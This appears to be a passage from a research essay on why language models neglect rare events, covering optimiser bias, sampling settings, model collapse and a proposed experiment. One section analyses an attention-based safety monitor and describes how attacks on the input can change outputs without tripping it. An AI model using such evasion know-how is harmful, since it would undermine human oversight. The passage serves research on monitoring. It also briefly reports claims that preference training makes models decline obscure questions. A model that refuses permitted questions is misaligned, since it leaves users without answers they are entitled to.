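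Cao and colleagues explain this by the number of items a model has seen only once. If an item's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −α, the chance of producing such an item after m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5, which they measured for code, a thousand times more data cuts that chance to a tenth. At α close to 1, as in ordinary text, the chance hardly falls, because new data keep introducing new rare items. This explanation does not assume limited capacity. They caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and they did not measure recall of rare facts.

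### Optimisation that favours frequent patterns

Most language models are trained with Adam, an algorithm that scales each parameter's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows how this can bias a model against rare words. Training raises a rare word's score a lot when the word appears and lowers it slightly each time it doesn't. In ordinary gradient descent, these changes balance when the predicted probability equals the word's true frequency. Adam shrinks the large increases much more than the small decreases, so the predicted probability settles too low.

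For a simplified version of Adam and a word that appears at regular intervals, the predicted probability tends to this fraction of the true one:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB).

Here q is the word's frequency, B is the number of training examples in a batch, and β₂ sets how far back Adam's running average reaches. The fraction is 77% at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5 and 3% at κ = 10. The formula doesn't include model size, and longer training doesn't remove the bias.

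Kar tested this on a small language model with an artificial vocabulary. Adam gave rare words about 7% of their true frequency on average at β₂ = 0.95, compared with 94% at β₂ = 0.999. The bias may matter less in large models, because with millions of word fragments per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare fragments, but fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches.

Changing the optimiser can also help a model learn rare facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on biographies of over 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned about the frequent people equally well with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser, but it learned about the rare ones much better with Muon. Muon gives similar weight to each independent direction in which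 the parameters could change, so frequent facts dominate the updates less.

Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the parts of the network that store associations. Since the model and data were the same, Adam must have left usable capacity unused, at least by the end of these runs. Some of the frequency cutoffs in earlier biography experiments might therefore be lower with a different optimiser.

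### Output settings and later training

A model can also have the right probability for a rare event and never mention it. Suppose it correctly gives a 1% chance that a report of a pump failure continues with a flood. Many systems sample only from the most likely words that together make up, say, 95% of the probability, which would exclude the flood. Another common setting, a temperature below 1, favours likely words. A temperature of 0.8 would reduce the flood's chance from 1% to 0.3%, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,600.

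Developers use these settings because unrestricted sampling produces too much nonsense. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made text more predictable but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that restored the balance was similar for small and large models.

The way a model generates text can lead it to underuse rare words even without a deliberate cutoff. *GRAFT* (2026) examines ELF, a family of language models that generate text by diffusion, without sampling individual words. Going by the published slopes, frequency falls about 94-fold between the 100th and the 10,000th most common word in human text, but about 280-fold in ELF's. Made-up proper nouns accounted for 3.53% of ELF's output in summaries, compared with 0.82% in human summaries. Larger versions had the same shortage of rare words, and undertraining couldn't explain it, since the smallest version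 had seen five times as much text as GPT-2 small. Translation, where the model can copy rare words from the source, was largely unaffected.

Later training is a plausible cause of neglect, but there is less evidence for it. In Cao and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also raised the log loss on human text, though that could reflect a change of style rather than lost facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) suggest in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that training on human preferences leads models to hedge or decline when asked about obscure subjects. A model that declines may still have the fact stored, so researchers would have to test the same facts before and after this training.

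*Hubble* (2025) provides more direct evidence of forgetting, though from the main stage of training. Its developers inserted chosen passages, including biographies, into the training text of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models could forget passages that did not reappear later in training. They also memorised the same passage better when there was less other training text. Either competition for capacity or forgetting could explain the second result, as with the biography thresholds.

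### When models learn from other models

Rare events can also disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Suppose one report in a thousand describes a dam failure, and each new model learns only from 1,000 reports written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the first set of 1,000 contains no dam failures, and in that case no later model can recover them. Over many generations, the chance of losing them rises to 99.9%, even if every model exactly matches the frequencies in its training data.

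Shumailov and colleagues consider this sampling error the main cause of collapse. They list as a secondary cause the limited range of patterns a network can represent, which is closer to a capacity limit.

They tested the process by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small language model, on the previous generation's output. Without any of the original text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20 to 28, an increase of about half a bit of log loss per word fragment. When each generation also received 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. Beam search, which they used to generate the text, may have contributed to the damage because it looks for likely continuations.

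In reply, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the most alarming results depend on discarding all earlier data in each generation. In reality, model-written text accumulates alongside human text, and several studies found that the average loss stays bounded under those conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict.

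This addresses the fear that future models will become useless, but not the concern about rare events. Errors about rare events barely change average loss, as the example of a danger understated a hundredfold showed. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some rare real data to be lost, though they don't know how much or how fast. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds that common output settings narrow the range of text that Llama 2 7B generates, so rare material can be missing even before sampling error has any effect. According to its theory, mixing in even a small amount of clean data eventually lets models improve again.

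### What each cause predicts

Comparing model sizes on the same data seems the obvious test of capacity. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four designs of language model on Wikipedia, each with roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters, and tested their recall with multiple-choice questions. For facts with fewer than about 1,000 mentions, all four larger models did better than their smaller versions, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. For more common facts, two did better and two did worse.

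A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but so would faster learning in larger models. If a larger model needs fewer examples to learn a fact, it will do better on rare facts even when the smaller model has unused capacity. The table shows how well a model should handle rare events under each explanation when a single factor changes, and which experiments have tested this.

| Change | Limited capacity, used well | Too few examples | Optimisation | Decoding | Later training |
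|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capacity, same data | Rarer facts gain most. Tested: biographies; Christoph and colleagues | Little change, unless larger models learn faster. Tested: LeBrun and colleagues | Little change | Little change. Tested: Cao and colleagues; *GRAFT* | No clear prediction |
| More frequent, same capacity | Gains above a threshold, losses elsewhere. Tested: biographies (gains only) | Gains, no losses elsewhere. Tested: storms | Gains. Tested: Kar; Wang and colleagues | Gains above the cutoff | Gains if examples continue. Tested: *Hubble* |
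| Higher stakes, same frequency | Gains, losses elsewhere. Tested: Pong (mostly gains); X-rays (worse than adjusting afterwards) | Little gain, or overfitting | Possible gains, no losses elsewhere | Gains only above the cutoff | Gains if later training uses the same stakes |
| More similar to common cases | Gains, because there is less to store. Tested: related facts | Gains, because common cases serve as examples. Tested: storms in other oceans | Gains | Little change | Less forgetting |
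| Time to think or look things up | Look-up helps, thinking rarely does. Tested: Wikipedia facts (thinking only) | Look-up helps, thinking rarely does. Tested: recent news (look-up only) | Thinking helps if the fact is stored | Drawing more samples helps | Thinking helps if the fact is stored |

Similarity and look-up do little to distinguish limited capacity from scarce data, because both would produce the same results. Frequency and stakes are more useful, but only if researchers also check what the model gets worse at. The storm experiment included that check, but the Pong and biography experiments did not.

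### Measuring safety with attention weights

In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (June 2026), Nguyen and Zhu propose using rational inattention to measure how far an attacker can change a model's output without setting off a monitor based on the model's attention weights.

Each attention head in a transformer gives every earlier word a score sᵢ and a weight αᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ). Nguyen and Zhu show that these weights maximise

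Σ αᵢsᵢ − τ·Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ,

which rewards high scores but also rewards spreading attention. The weights have the same exponential form as Matějka and McKay's formula for an agent who pays for information.

The resemblance does not extend to the part of the theory that explains neglect. In that formula, the factor P(a) can be zero, which rules out an action. Attention weights have no such factor, so every earlier word gets some weight. The size of the attention head sets τ, whereas in the theory a cost of information does. Any weights of this exponential form solve a problem of this kind, however poor the scores are, so the proof can't show that a model attends to the right words.

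The monitor for each head is

ΔV = τ·ln Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) − max sᵢ.

With τ = 8, as in the models tested, ΔV is 5.5 when two words have equal scores and about 0.05 when one score is 40 higher. Nguyen and Zhu treat values near zero as close to full rationality, but a head that concentrates on the wrong word would also have a ΔV near zero.

The safety measure is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence an attack can cause between the model's normal and altered predictions, given limits on the size of the attack and on the monitor. Nguyen and Zhu derive an upper bound on this divergence from the change in the model's internal representation. They also warn that the monitor can miss attacks in directions that every head's key matrix ignores, and recommend checking for such directions.

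That check would not be enough. In a single layer with a fixed query, an attack on a word leaves the attention scores unchanged if it satisfies one equation per head. With 12 heads and 768 numbers per word, the attack can vary along at least 756 dimensions without changing the scores. Later layers might still reveal it.

The experiments used two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, and ambiguous sentences ending in "because it is". Some attacks changed GPT-2's prediction for a gate from "open" to "unlocked", or for a restaurant from "open" to "closed". Several large changes to GPT-2's output stayed within or close to the monitor's limit, while many large changes to GPT-Neo's output exceeded it. The measure can therefore distinguish these two models under one kind of attack. It does not show that either model has limited capacity or allocates attention well, and the tests did not vary the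 frequency or stakes of any event.

### An experiment to separate capacity from data

A better test would vary the amount of competing information while keeping the rare examples the same. Researchers could train models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, the scale of the smaller Hubble runs.

About 60 billion of these fragments would consist of 20 million invented company records, each containing 50 bits of arbitrary detail and appearing 100 times. In earlier experiments, models stored about one bit per parameter at 100 exposures, so the records would fill the smaller model's capacity but only an eighth of the larger one's. The rest would be ordinary web text mixed with reports of a million invented dam failures, each also containing 50 bits of arbitrary detail but appearing only 50 times.

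A second version of the training text would contain only 200,000 company records, each repeated 10,000 times. Those records would use just 1% of the smaller model's capacity. The dam reports, their spacing and the total amount of text would stay the same.

| Model and training text | Dam reports if capacity is the limit | Dam reports if 50 examples are too few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 million company records | Not recalled | Not recalled |
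| 1 billion parameters, 200,000 company records | Recalled | Not recalled |
| 8 billion parameters, 20 million company records | Recalled | Not recalled, unless larger models learn faster |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 million company records, 200 appearances per dam report | Recalled, with about a million company records lost | Recalled, with no company records lost |

The last row tests for displacement. To test whether the model also allocates its capacity well, researchers could go back to 50 appearances and multiply the loss on every dam report by a constant weight. Company records appear twice as often, so an ideal learner should switch to the dam reports once the weight passes 2. It should ignore them at a weight of 1.5 and store them at 3, again displacing company records.

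Several controls would deal with the rival causes:

- **Optimisation:** Repeat the first run with Muon. If the small model then recalls the dam reports without losing company records, Adam had left capacity unused.
- **Forgetting:** Space the reports evenly, and test recall both soon after an appearance and much later.
- **Decoding and later training:** Measure the probability of the correct answer directly, before any instruction tuning.
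- **Comprehension:** Vary the wording of the reports, and check that the model can answer when a report is in front of it.

Forgetting would be the hardest cause to rule out. Once a model has learned the 200,000 repeated records, they change its parameters only slightly, so they might also disturb its memory of the dam reports less. If recall of the dam reports rises after each appearance and then fades, the displacement test would be a better guide than the comparison between the two training texts.

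The experiment is feasible, since 100 chips could finish it in about three days. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment, so the four runs that combine the two model sizes with the two training texts would need about 10²² operations. The three-day estimate assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.
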